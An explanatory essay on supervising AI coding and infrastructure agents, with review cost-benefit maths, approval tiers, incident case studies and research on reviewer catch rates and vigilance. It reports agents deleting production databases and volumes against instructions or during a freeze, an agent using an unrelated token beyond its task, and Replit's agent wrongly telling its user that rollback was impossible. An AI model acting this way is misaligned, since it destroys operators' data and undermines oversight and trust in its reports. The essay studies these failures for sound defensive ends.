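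Trade-offs between people's interests are the clearest case of a decision that needs someone with the authority to make it. Suppose the shop's website is overloaded. An agent could keep the checkout working by switching off product search, by slowing the service for customers on a free plan, or by pausing the reports that warehouse staff need to send out today's orders. It might estimate the harm to each group more accurately than any engineer could. That estimate would be useful, but it wouldn't settle who ought to bear the harm.

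The company's managers have the authority to decide which customers an outage affects most, within the limits of its contracts. If they decide in advance that the checkout comes first and the free plan last, an agent can apply that order at night without waking anybody. If they have decided nothing, asking the on-call engineer may not help, because she may have no more authority than the agent to make that choice.

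### When a review is worth its cost

When the grounds for asking a person rest on skill, a simple calculation shows whether to ask. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, *q* the reviewer's catch rate (the share of wrong actions she stops), and *c* the cost of one review.

Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, a bad action gets through only when the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* + *c*. The second amount is smaller, and the review is worth having, when

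*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

All the figures below are invented. The review takes ten minutes of an engineer's time and costs $15.

| Action | *p* | *L* | *q* | Value of the review | Ask, if a review costs $15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a database, attentive reviewer | 0.1% | $500,000 | 0.8 | $400 | Yes |
| Delete a database, inattentive reviewer | 0.1% | $500,000 | 0.14 | $70 | Yes |
| Restart a replaceable server | 1% | $200 | 0.8 | $1.60 | No |

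The agent is ten times as likely to be wrong about the restart, but a mistaken deletion costs 2,500 times as much. If a team sent both to a reviewer because both change production, it would spend $15 reviewing each restart to save $1.60.

In the middle row, a review by an inattentive person is worth its $15 cost, but it reduces the expected loss only from $500 to $430. At these stakes, a reviewer who caught just 3% of bad deletions would break even. The rule shows only whether a review is better than none, so a company that relied on it alone might believe it had protected the database when it had barely done so.

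With the attentive reviewer, the agent's error rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 27,000 before the company could stop asking for review. Reducing the loss from each error is usually easier. Suppose the agent has to save a copy of the database before deleting anything, and someone has confirmed that the team can restore from such copies. If a wrong deletion then costs $5,000 in disruption, the review is worth only $4, and the agent can go ahead without it.

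In practice nobody knows *p* very well. The agents in Incident-Arena made forbidden changes in about 15% of trials, but those trials were hour-long repairs that the researchers designed to be difficult, so the figure is weak evidence about routine deletions. A company could count mistakes in its own records, but to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 deletions in a row without a mistake. Few teams delete that many databases, and the agent's model would probably have changed several times before they finished.

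The calculation also leaves things out, such as delay. If the shop is losing $100 a minute and the reviewer takes ten minutes to answer, the cost of a review rises to $1,015. The rule then implies that the agent should delete the database without asking, which is absurd. The mistake is to consider only two options, asking and acting. The agent could ask and, while it waits, do something easy to reverse, such as sending customers to a spare copy of the service.

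Averages are a poor guide to losses that a business can't survive. A shop that would close after losing $500,000 should pay much more than $400 to prevent it. If the company counts only its own losses in *L*, it leaves out those of customers whose orders disappear.

The rule treats each action separately, but individually harmless steps can add up to a disaster, as when an agent removes one kind of backup after another. It also assumes a fixed catch rate, although each additional request may make the reviewer less attentive to the next. The rule doesn't cover authority, so even when *p* is zero, an agent may need permission from someone entitled to give it.

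### Whether a person improves the decision

The rule counts the bad actions a reviewer stops but not the good ones she refuses. If she often blocks correct repairs, the company may be worse off for asking her. A broader study, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone.

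Combinations of people and AI tended to perform worse than the better of the two alone on tasks that involved making decisions, and did better on tasks that involved creating content. They also tended to beat the better of the two when people were stronger than the AI on their own, and to fall short of it when the AI was stronger. One plausible explanation is that people find it hard to tell when to rely on the AI and when to overrule it. Whichever of the two is weaker at a task may also be worse at judging the other's answer.

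These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's kind of agent existed, so they are useful as history but provide little evidence about current models. Most also measured how well people and AI did on average. A company might accept a few more wrongly refused restarts to prevent one deletion, and an average that weighted all mistakes equally would hide that benefit.

If the pattern holds for infrastructure, the value of a reviewer's judgement depends on how good she is at the particular job compared with the agent. People still seem to be well ahead at repairing databases. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a 2026 benchmark in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated method repaired 17.9%. These figures don't show how well the administrators would have reviewed an agent's proposals, particularly with less time to look.

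As agents become better than people at a job, a reviewer who is there for her skill may introduce errors, and at some point the company should stop asking her. This doesn't apply to people who are there because the decision is theirs. Managers who choose which customers lose service, for example, keep that choice even when an agent becomes better at predicting the consequences, just as a patient can still refuse an operation when surgeons improve.

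### Sorting actions into tiers

No team can estimate *p*, *q* and *L* for every command an agent runs, so teams usually sort actions into a few risk tiers and set a level of approval for each. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends one such scheme, and Surapani and colleagues propose another.

| Kind of action | AWS | Surapani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | The agent proceeds alone | The agent proceeds under narrow permissions, and the system keeps a log |
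| Changes with low or medium risk | One person approves | The server carries out additional checks |
| Deletions, payments and messages to outsiders | Stricter approval, by one or more people or through a separate channel | The owner approves again |
| Changes to permissions, and deployments | No specific advice | The owner approves again |

The two schemes agree on the least and most risky actions but differ on those in between. AWS would have a person approve even low-risk changes, whereas Surapani and colleagues leave medium-risk ones to software. By the invented figures, restarting a replaceable server is better left to software, because a person's review costs about nine times what it saves. AWS itself warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping.

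A reviewer can approve a type of routine operation once, and later operations that match it go ahead without her. AWS advises limiting such an approval to a particular command or resource, making it easy to withdraw, and excluding high-risk operations or asking for confirmation again at intervals. The shop's engineer, for example, might allow the agent to restart any of the ten web servers, one at a time. She would be judging whether this is safe in general, and would have no chance to notice if the other nine servers were already failing on a particular night.

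Both schemes let agents read without asking permission, although an agent can get the database password just by reading Terraform's state file. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in the work they reviewed that limits what an agent can learn by combining permitted reads. Each read is checked separately, with no check on whether the task required all of them together.

The middle tier requires a way to recognise low-risk changes. AWS recommends considering the type of action, what it affects and the circumstances of the request, such as the time of day or recent anomalies. It advises customers to use fixed rules for the final classification. A language model may advise, but a hostile instruction hidden in a file it reads could cause it to label a dangerous request as safe.

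Fixed rules can miss risks because a small change can have large effects. A rule based only on the type of action would classify a new maintenance window for a database as low-risk, even if the window includes the present moment and so triggers every pending change. To prevent this, whoever wrote the rule would need to have foreseen the problem and included checks for the current time and pending changes.

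Tiers of this kind deal mainly with irreversibility and blast radius, which are often visible in the action itself, unlike the other grounds for requiring a person's judgement. A request to delete the idle server that finance uses would at least go to a person because it is a deletion, though perhaps to the wrong person. But slowing the service for free-plan customers may take only a one-line change to a setting, which either scheme could allow with one quick approval or none. A company that wants its managers to make that choice has to specify it as a separate decision, whatever command would carry it out. Surapani and colleagues say that the people who deploy an agent should set the boundary explicitly and in a form that others can audit. Otherwise the boundary will depend on which tools the agent happens to have.

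## What went wrong when a person was in charge and the system was still lost?

Risk tiers and approval settings help only if they apply when an agent is about to do damage. In several failures from 2025 and 2026, a capable person was responsible for a live system, but an agent still damaged it or gave the advice that led to the damage. The loss of an online course platform is the best documented of these failures, because its owner recorded what he decided and believed at each step.

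### One evening at DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, a community whose free courses in data and machine-learning engineering have drawn more than 100,000 people. He runs the course platform alone on AWS and manages it with Terraform, which he also teaches. Its database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how he lost it, and he gave more details in Rootly's interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. His timeline puts the deletion at about 11 pm on Thursday 26 February 2026, and press coverage followed in March.

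Grigorev was using Claude Code to move the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. The agent recommended giving the new site its own Terraform project. He overruled it because sharing the course platform's private network would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. After that, a Terraform command meant for the new site could also affect the course platform. The platform's test and production databases already shared a state file, since he worked alone and saw no reason to separate them.

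Grigorev also ran the agent in the mode that skips permission checks. At about 10 pm it produced a plan and told him Terraform needed to create around a hundred resources. He had expected five or six. While he was taking in the number, the agent was applying the plan. He stopped it and asked why there were so many, and the agent replied that Terraform had no record of any existing resources. He had recently changed computers. He thought the state file was in shared storage on AWS, but it was on the old machine.

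Up to this point, his supervision had worked fairly well. He knew roughly what the plan should contain, saw that the number was wrong and intervened, and the only harm was some duplicate resources. With a prompt before `apply`, he would probably have avoided even those.

He then asked the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete them. According to the interview, he told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. Neither account mentions him receiving a list. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them, which sounded right to him.

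Meanwhile Grigorev went to his old computer, packed the Terraform folder into an archive, including the state file, and copied it across. The agent was still deleting, but he thought the cleanup had finished and pointed it to the archive so it could compare the new resources with the old ones. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked the archive into its working folder and the production state file replaced the one that listed only the duplicates.

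Some of the duplicates were hard to remove one at a time. The agent wrote that it would run `terraform destroy` instead, since this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev found that logical, because Terraform had created the duplicates and so could remove them. He would have been right with the earlier state file, but with the new one the command covered the whole course platform.

His two accounts differ a little. In the written one, the agent announces what it will do and he doesn't stop it. In the interview, the agent makes a suggestion and he remembers thinking "Let's nuke it." No prompt held the agent back in either account. His timeline describes an "auto-approve" command, so Terraform would not have waited for anyone to type "yes" either. He had a chance to object, but he would have needed to know that the state file had changed, and that wasn't in the agent's message.

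He learned what had happened when the course site wouldn't load. In the AWS console, the database, the private network and the load balancers were missing. At first he was calm, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 am. That night's backup was listed in the log, but the backup itself was gone. AWS's support staff later told him that the deletion request had also covered the snapshots.

Grigorev's support plan didn't let him report a technical fault, so around midnight he upgraded it, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS answered within 40 minutes. Its staff had found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his own account, and they made it available to him about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, leaves out the recovery, giving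 the impression that he lost everything permanently. That might have happened, since he had never arranged for AWS to keep the snapshot and didn't know it existed.

Grigorev says the incident was his fault. He had let the agent run `plan`, `apply` and `destroy` and so "removed the last safety layer", and he had relied on backups without fully testing whether he could restore them. He doesn't blame Claude, though he points out that he wouldn't have made this mistake by hand. Someone who had just unpacked a production state file into the working folder would know what `terraform destroy` was about to do, but Grigorev had left the unpacking to the agent and so lacked the knowledge he needed to judge the next step.

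Grigorev blames his reliance on the agent and his confidence in his own Terraform skills. It was late in the evening, but he doesn't mention being tired, and there is no evidence that tiredness contributed.

Most of his changes make a deletion harder to carry out or easier to survive:

- The agent may no longer run Terraform commands or write files. Grigorev reads every plan and runs the commands himself.
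- The state file is in shared storage on AWS, so it no longer depends on one laptop.
- Deletion protection is on, both in Terraform and in AWS.
- He keeps copies of the data that Terraform doesn't manage.
- Every night a program restores the latest backup to a fresh database and runs a simple query to check that it works.

He also gave the new site its own Terraform project, as the agent had first recommended. He kept both projects in one AWS account because he thinks separate accounts are too much work for one person. In the interview he said he had been overconfident in his Terraform skills and probably still is.

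### Two agents that asked nobody

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted executive records belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, without giving him a chance to object. Fortune reported that the agent also deleted live data on over 1,190 companies, all during a "code and action freeze" Lemkin had declared, when nothing was supposed to change. He had also told it not to proceed without a person's approval. By Huang's account, he had written important limits in capital letters, and the agent had performed well enough for eight days before the deletion.

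The freeze was an instruction to the agent, and no technical barrier enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working on the development version had been able to delete production data, which he called "unacceptable".

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. He recovered the data anyway. If he had taken the agent's word, he might have given up on records he could still restore. He told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged what the agent told him about the deletion.

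The agent also wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. This explanation is no more trustworthy than the claim about rollback, because a model asked to explain its behaviour produces a plausible account that may not match the real cause.

Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, improve its rollback, and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separating the databases would have protected Lemkin even from an agent that ignored every instruction.

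Nine months later, another agent reached production from a test system by a less direct route. Jer Crane runs PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. His account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened on Friday 24 April 2026. He was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job on the company's test copy when it found a credential that didn't match. To fix this, it set out to delete a volume (a storage disk) at the hosting company Railway.

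The agent had no credential for deleting volumes, so it searched for one and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses, and he didn't know it also permitted deletions. The agent sent Railway a single request, and in nine seconds Railway's system deleted the production volume and the backups stored on it.

Crane's main safeguard was a set of written rules for the agent. When he asked for an explanation, the agent quoted the rules and listed those it had broken, including one against guessing. Crane presents this as a confession, but the rule it quoted against destructive commands is about Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and its wording doesn't cover disks at a hosting company. A careful engineer would have understood that the same caution applied. The rule was still a weak safeguard because its wording was narrow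 and nothing enforced it.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the newest backup he could find, which was three months old, and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

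Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company recovered the database with all its data. Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, whether or not a customer has set up backups. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* says the restoration took about an hour. As with DataTalks.Club, the data survived because the provider had a copy that its customer didn't know about.

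Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's access can be limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, or to one project and environment, but conceded that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required. If Crane had chosen a token limited to the test environment, the agent could not have used it to delete the production disk. Crane also wanted tokens that allow only certain operations, such as changing web addresses, but the limits Abdelwahab describes don't offer this.

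Railway also admitted that its safeguards had been uneven. A person who deleted a volume in its web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API took effect at once. Since the incident, Railway has applied the 48-hour delay to both and also delays the deletion of backups. In his post, written before the recovery, Crane mostly demanded changes from suppliers, such as a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. He advised other customers to check what their tokens permit and whether they have backups elsewhere.

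### Amazon's disputed outages

Grigorev and Crane published their own accounts. For two cases at Amazon, the public has to rely on conflicting accounts from anonymous employees and from Amazon itself, which sells AI tools, so neither source is ideal.

The first is the 13-hour outage in December 2025 that Huang describes. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let the coding tool Kiro change an AWS system, and that the tool itself chose to delete and recreate the environment. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention.

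Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role that gave someone's account the wrong permissions. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The disruption affected one service, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it.

These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon's statement explains why nothing prevented the change, but it doesn't mention what Kiro chose to do or why. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon's AWS*, which also draws on the Financial Times, reports that Kiro had the permissions of the engineer overseeing it, and that these were broader than intended, so the change went through without the usual sign-off by several people. If this is correct,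 the outage required both a bad choice by the agent and a bad permission setting. Huang treats the tool's choice as the established cause, which is more than the public evidence supports.

Amazon described the incident to the Financial Times as "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Gizmodo objected that a person could have made the same mistake, but an agent made this one. Both statements can be true, since better access controls would have stopped the deletion whoever attempted it, and an engineer might never have attempted it.

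We also don't know whether anyone approved the change. Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action by default, an AWS spokesperson said, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. So someone had either changed that setting or approved the action. The senior employee's remark suggests the setting had been changed, but Amazon hasn't said which happened. It has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production.

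The Financial Times also reported that AI tools had contributed to a second disruption. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place in another part of Amazon, so the dispute was partly about which division had the outage.

The other Amazon case, which involves advice, is a series of four severe incidents that hit the company's retail website within a week in early March 2026. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* relays reports that in one of them, on 2 March, shoppers saw wrong delivery times, which led to about 120,000 lost orders. Another began at around 2 pm Eastern time on 5 March and lasted about six hours. Amazon attributed it to "a software code deployment", according to Rooprai, reporting for Reuters. At its peak, about 22,000 people had reported problems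 to the tracking site Downdetector.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document for a meeting about the outages. The Financial Times, which saw two versions, reported that the first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, and that the phrase was removed before the meeting.

Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said its own systems had let the engineer's mistake affect more than it should have. It didn't say which outage this was, so outsiders can't tell whether the lost orders had anything to do with AI.

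According to Amazon, the engineer made the decision and carried it out, and the tool only supplied information. Under most permission schemes this is the safest arrangement. It still failed, because the engineer had no sign that the advice was based on an old page. If the tool had shown the page and the date of its last edit, the engineer would have had a reason to doubt the advice.

Amazon and the press also disagree about the remedy. Fortune (2026) repeated the Financial Times's report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Roytburg, citing CNBC, quotes a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, who promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. The Safety Mag describes this as a 90-day period in which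 engineers on the affected systems must get extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated checks. Amazon's denial would be consistent with those rules if they apply to every change on these systems, whether or not anyone used AI.

A senior engineer asked to sign off might have caught the wiki mistake if she happened to know that the page was out of date, but if she had checked the same wiki, she would have signed. An anonymous Amazon engineer quoted in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) said that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". That is one person's impression of a very large company, but if it is even partly right, adding reviewers will achieve less than Amazon hopes.

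### The cases compared

| Case | Was a person asked? | Did the person understand the request? | Could the person have stopped it? | Was the loss reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | No, although he had told the agent to ask | There was no request | Unclear; his instructions had no effect | Yes, by a rollback the agent had said wouldn't work |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Disputed; reportedly not | No request is public | Yes, with correct permissions or the usual sign-off | Service returned, reportedly after 13 hours |
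| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | The agent told him in the chat but didn't have to wait | No, he didn't know the state file had changed | Yes, if he had objected at once | Yes, after about 24 hours, from a copy AWS had kept |
| Amazon retail, March 2026 (the wiki incident) | The engineer acted on the tool's advice | No, the advice was out of date | Yes, by checking the advice first | Service returned; Amazon gives no figure for lost orders |
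| PocketOS, April 2026 | No | There was no request | Not in nine seconds | Yes, from Railway's offsite backups, after more than 30 hours |

Grigorev is the only person in the table known to have read a description of the destructive step before an agent took it. The cases therefore provide little evidence about how well people review requests, which researchers have measured in experiments. They provide better evidence about missing barriers, because in at least three of the five, an agent had access to a production system that its task didn't require it to change.

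We can't calculate a failure rate from publicised failures either, because nobody publishes how many times agents changed production systems under supervision without causing trouble. An engineer who sees that a plan would delete the wrong database and clicks "deny" has nothing newsworthy to report. The outcomes may be unrepresentative too. Every system in the table was recovered, but a company that lost its data permanently might prefer not to disclose it.

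The number of failures is uncertain because people often report them before they know what happened. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (2026) wrote on Railway's user forum in May that Railway's agent had erased a database with no backup. According to Railway's automated reply, his own screenshots marked both the deletion and the replacement volume as "Discarded", which meant that Railway had never applied either change.

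## How often does a supervising person catch a bad action?

An approval log records what a supervisor allowed and refused, but not what she should have refused. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Supervision would be perfect if the refused 3% were exactly the bad requests, and nearly worthless if users refused 3% at random. Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which actions are bad, and the simplest way to know is to plant bad actions among the requests.

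Hardly any studies have measured how often a person supervising an AI agent catches a bad action. *Let the Agent Do It?* found no earlier study of how developers understand and decide on individual permission requests. Two experiments from 2026 did count successes and failures. One tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command, and the other tested whether programmers would find a hidden defect in code written by an agent.

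### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

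Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports in how many cases the check and the tester disagreed, and the other figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
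| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Having these testers review the commands that the automated check allowed would have added very little. They refused only 6 of those 116 commands, so the number stopped would have risen from 937 to 943.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had got through 50 prompts before seeing it may have been clicking quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when the command would appear.

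Engineers guarding their own production database would probably do better than 13.6%. The testers had nothing to lose if a disposable environment broke, and approving everything may have seemed a sensible way to get through paid work. But they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas the request that led to the loss of Alexey Grigorev's course platform seemed logical to him when he read it.

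Anthropic's article also gives no figure from this study for how often the testers or the automated check refused harmless commands. The check's catch rate means little without its rate of false alarms, because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones and still be useless. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands either.

The article was written to announce that auto mode would become the default, so Anthropic had an interest in these results. But Anthropic still advises having people review high-stakes infrastructure changes, which makes sense only if those people are much more careful than the testers were.

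In the invented example of the database deletion, a reviewer who caught 14% of bad actions reduced the expected loss by $70. Testers caught 5% late in a session, and at that rate the same review would save $25, not much more than its $15 cost.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, all from accounts that allow Anthropic to use their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

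Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how the flagging differs between modes. Suppose each mode had 63 sessions with serious harm, but the software flagged agents working alone more readily, picking out 2,625 auto-mode sessions and 1,000 manual ones. The results would be the published 2.4% for auto mode and 6.3% for manual, even though both modes had the same number of seriously harmful sessions.

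People also choose their approval mode, and an engineer about to work on a production database has good reason to pick manual approval. Manual sessions may therefore involve production systems more often, so they could contain more serious harm even if the people in them reviewed requests well.

Another reason for caution is that the gap was much smaller outside the experiment. In the experiment, testers let 86.4% of dangerous commands through, nearly eight times the automated check's 11%. If agents attempted harmful actions equally often in both kinds of session, and both kinds of reviewer performed as they did in the experiment, serious harm should have been about eight times as common under manual approval, but it was 2.6 times as common. Perhaps people take more care with their own systems, or the automated check does less well on commands that nobody planted, or the sessions weren't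 comparable.

### Code that looked fine

In the other experiment, participants had much more to judge from than a single prompt. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, which was correct in two tasks, failed the checks that came with the task in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning an error that those checks didn't detect. Participants could read the code, run their own examples, question the agent and edit anything. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

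One task was to add up what each member of a club owed. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this error, but anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the charge still owed instead of a zero balance.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. (The outcome of one task is missing.) The rate varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing defect, but only one of 12 noticed that a scheduling function merged two classes when one ended exactly as the next began. With other defects, the overall rate could easily have been 20% or 60%.

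In most of the misses, the participant had reviewed the work. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant went beyond the required checks. But in 23 cases the extra checking was only general, such as rerunning an old example or asking the agent whether its code was correct. In 35 cases the participant produced a result that exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the result and didn't see what it meant.

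People who missed a defect were usually sure of their work. Dissanayake and colleagues asked for a confidence rating out of 5 after each task, and 34 of the 43 misses, or 79%, came with a 4 or a 5. This barely changed after participants learned, three tasks in, that some of their solutions had failed. A manager would therefore learn very little by asking an engineer whether she is sure about a migration. It might be better to ask how thoroughly she checked compared with her usual standard. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught.

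Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the defect, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent checking. When they caught the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time without typing, about 62% against 43%, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Software that treated inactivity as a sign of inattention would therefore have rated participants as less attentive on the tasks where they caught the defect.

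Dissanayake and colleagues also found that better programmers caught more defects. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of working with agents made no detectable difference. If that is right, a year of using agents won't by itself make someone a good reviewer, and if supervising agents weakens programming skill, it will make reviewers worse.

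A visible failure may make people more careful, though not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task whose code had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this result is only suggestive. The evidence that people can improve is somewhat stronger. The share of defects resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions did.

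This was code review, which differs from supervising an agent on a live system. Some differences make bad actions harder to catch on a live system. An engineer can't try out the deletion of a production database the way a programmer can run doubtful code. Also, a third of the tasks had a silent defect, a far higher proportion than an engineer would meet among an agent's requests. But some bad actions are easier to spot, since "1 to destroy" in a Terraform plan is more noticeable than a missing subtraction in code. The 39% figure is therefore an unreliable guide to infrastructure work. The pattern of checking the wrong thing and then confidently approving seems much more likely to carry over, since that is roughly what happened to Grigorev.

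### Watching for something rare

Psychologists studied people who supervise machines long before AI agents existed. During the Second World War, British airmen who watched radar screens for German submarines missed more of them as their flights went on, although the airmen were well trained and had good reason to stay alert. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

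In Mackworth's test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a pointer moved round a blank dial by one step every second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every hundred moves, and the person watching had to report each skip. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book about the work of tank crews, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session.

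Half an hour's rest restored performance completely. A telephone call mid-session urging the person to try harder did the same, at least for a while. Telling people in advance that they would need to be especially alert at a certain time had no effect, so companies that rely on reminding engineers to read carefully may see little benefit.

Researchers still disagree about why performance declines. People may become worse at telling a skip from an ordinary step, become more reluctant to report a skip they are unsure of, or stop looking for a time. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, points out that the last of these is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two.

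Mackworth's test resembles the work of a supervisor on the loop, who has to notice the one action she should stop. It is less like an approval prompt, because the agent waits for an answer and the supervisor can't miss the request. Still, pace may matter for both kinds of supervision. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect fewer signals when events come faster, even if the proportion that need a response stays the same, and that irregular timing also reduces detection. An agent's requests tend to arrive in irregular bursts.

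People miss rare targets even over short periods. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool in cluttered, overlapping pictures. When few pictures contained a tool, people became much worse at finding it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, people missed targets four times as often when 1% of bags contained one as when half did.

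Experiments cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of the pictures. Their paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributes most of the misses to wandering thoughts. Some misses seem to have a simpler cause, which is that people press the key just before they notice the target. In one set of experiments, people who could take back their last answer corrected many of their mistakes.

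A better agent proposes fewer bad actions, but their rarity may make each one harder for a supervising person to catch. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game whose players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. As an illustration, reviewers who performed like those players would miss 16 bad actions if 200 of every 10,000 were bad. If a better agent proposed only 10 bad actions in 10,000, they would miss about 7. The agent would be proposing 20 times fewer bad actions, but the number that went ahead would fall by only about half.

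A company that measured its reviewers' catch rate with an unreliable agent should not assume the rate will hold with a reliable one. The reliable agent would still be safer, and results from pictures of luggage may not apply to Terraform plans.

The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and others, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. This helped people find more rare targets afterwards, but it also led them to report more targets that weren't there.

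### Trusting a machine that is usually right

The searchers in those experiments had no help, but a person supervising an agent usually has the agent's explanation of what it proposes to do and why. These explanations also cause problems.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Sometimes the software missed one, and the person was supposed to notice. For some people, the software's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

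After about 20 minutes, the people whose software never varied were missing substantially more of its failures. When monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures well. So people missed failures because they had other work to do while the software behaved predictably. An engineer who writes her own code while an agent changes a server is in much the same position.

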